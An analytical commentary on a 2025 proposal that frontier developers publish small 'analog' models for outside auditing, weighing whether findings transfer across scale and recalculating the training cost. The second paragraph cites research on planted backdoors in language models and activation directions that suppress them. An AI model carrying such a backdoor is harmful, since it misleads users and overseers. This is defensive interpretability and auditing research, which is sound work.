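*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring each frontier developer to publish a small "analog" model within one to three months of releasing a large one, so that everyone has something to study while the large model stays private. The analog would have a similar architecture, the same training data and 0.5% to 5% of the large model's parameters, or about 2 to 20 billion for a model the size of Trinity Large. The developer would then post-train the analog by distillation from the large model.

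The proposal depends on findings carrying over from small models to models 20 to 200 times as large. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers found a direction in the activations of a 0.5-billion-parameter model that suppressed a planted backdoor. The researchers translated the direction for models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where it cut the backdoor's success rate from nearly 100% to under 5%. In another experiment, directions from models of 1 and 3 billion parameters worked in an 8-billion-parameter model. These results are encouraging, but the largest jump in size was eightfold.

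Researchers also disagree about whether small models have the behaviour worth studying. Upadhyay and colleagues hold that abilities grow smoothly with size. But seven of the 12 researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed mentioned abilities that appear only in large models, and a small stand-in would not help auditors study those.

The estimated cost is $92,759 for a model with 8 billion parameters, including $70,053 for 5,700 chip-hours of training from scratch. That looks far too low if the model is trained on the same data as Trinity Large, which used 17 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the smaller model would need about 8 × 10²³ operations. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a generous rate, 5,700 chip-hours provide only about 2 × 10²², a fortieth of that. Sharing infrastructure with the large model, which Upadhyay and colleagues argue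 is possible, wouldn't reduce the arithmetic. At 40 times the estimate, the training would cost about $2.8 million, which a frontier developer could still afford.

The published stand-in would be a small assistant, so it wouldn't give auditors a base checkpoint. But the developer would have one after training the small model from scratch and before distillation, and could publish it too for little more than the cost of hosting. Researchers could then compare two versions of the small model, both trained on the same data as a frontier model. They would learn what distillation changed in the small model, which may differ from what reinforcement learning and safety training changed in the large one.
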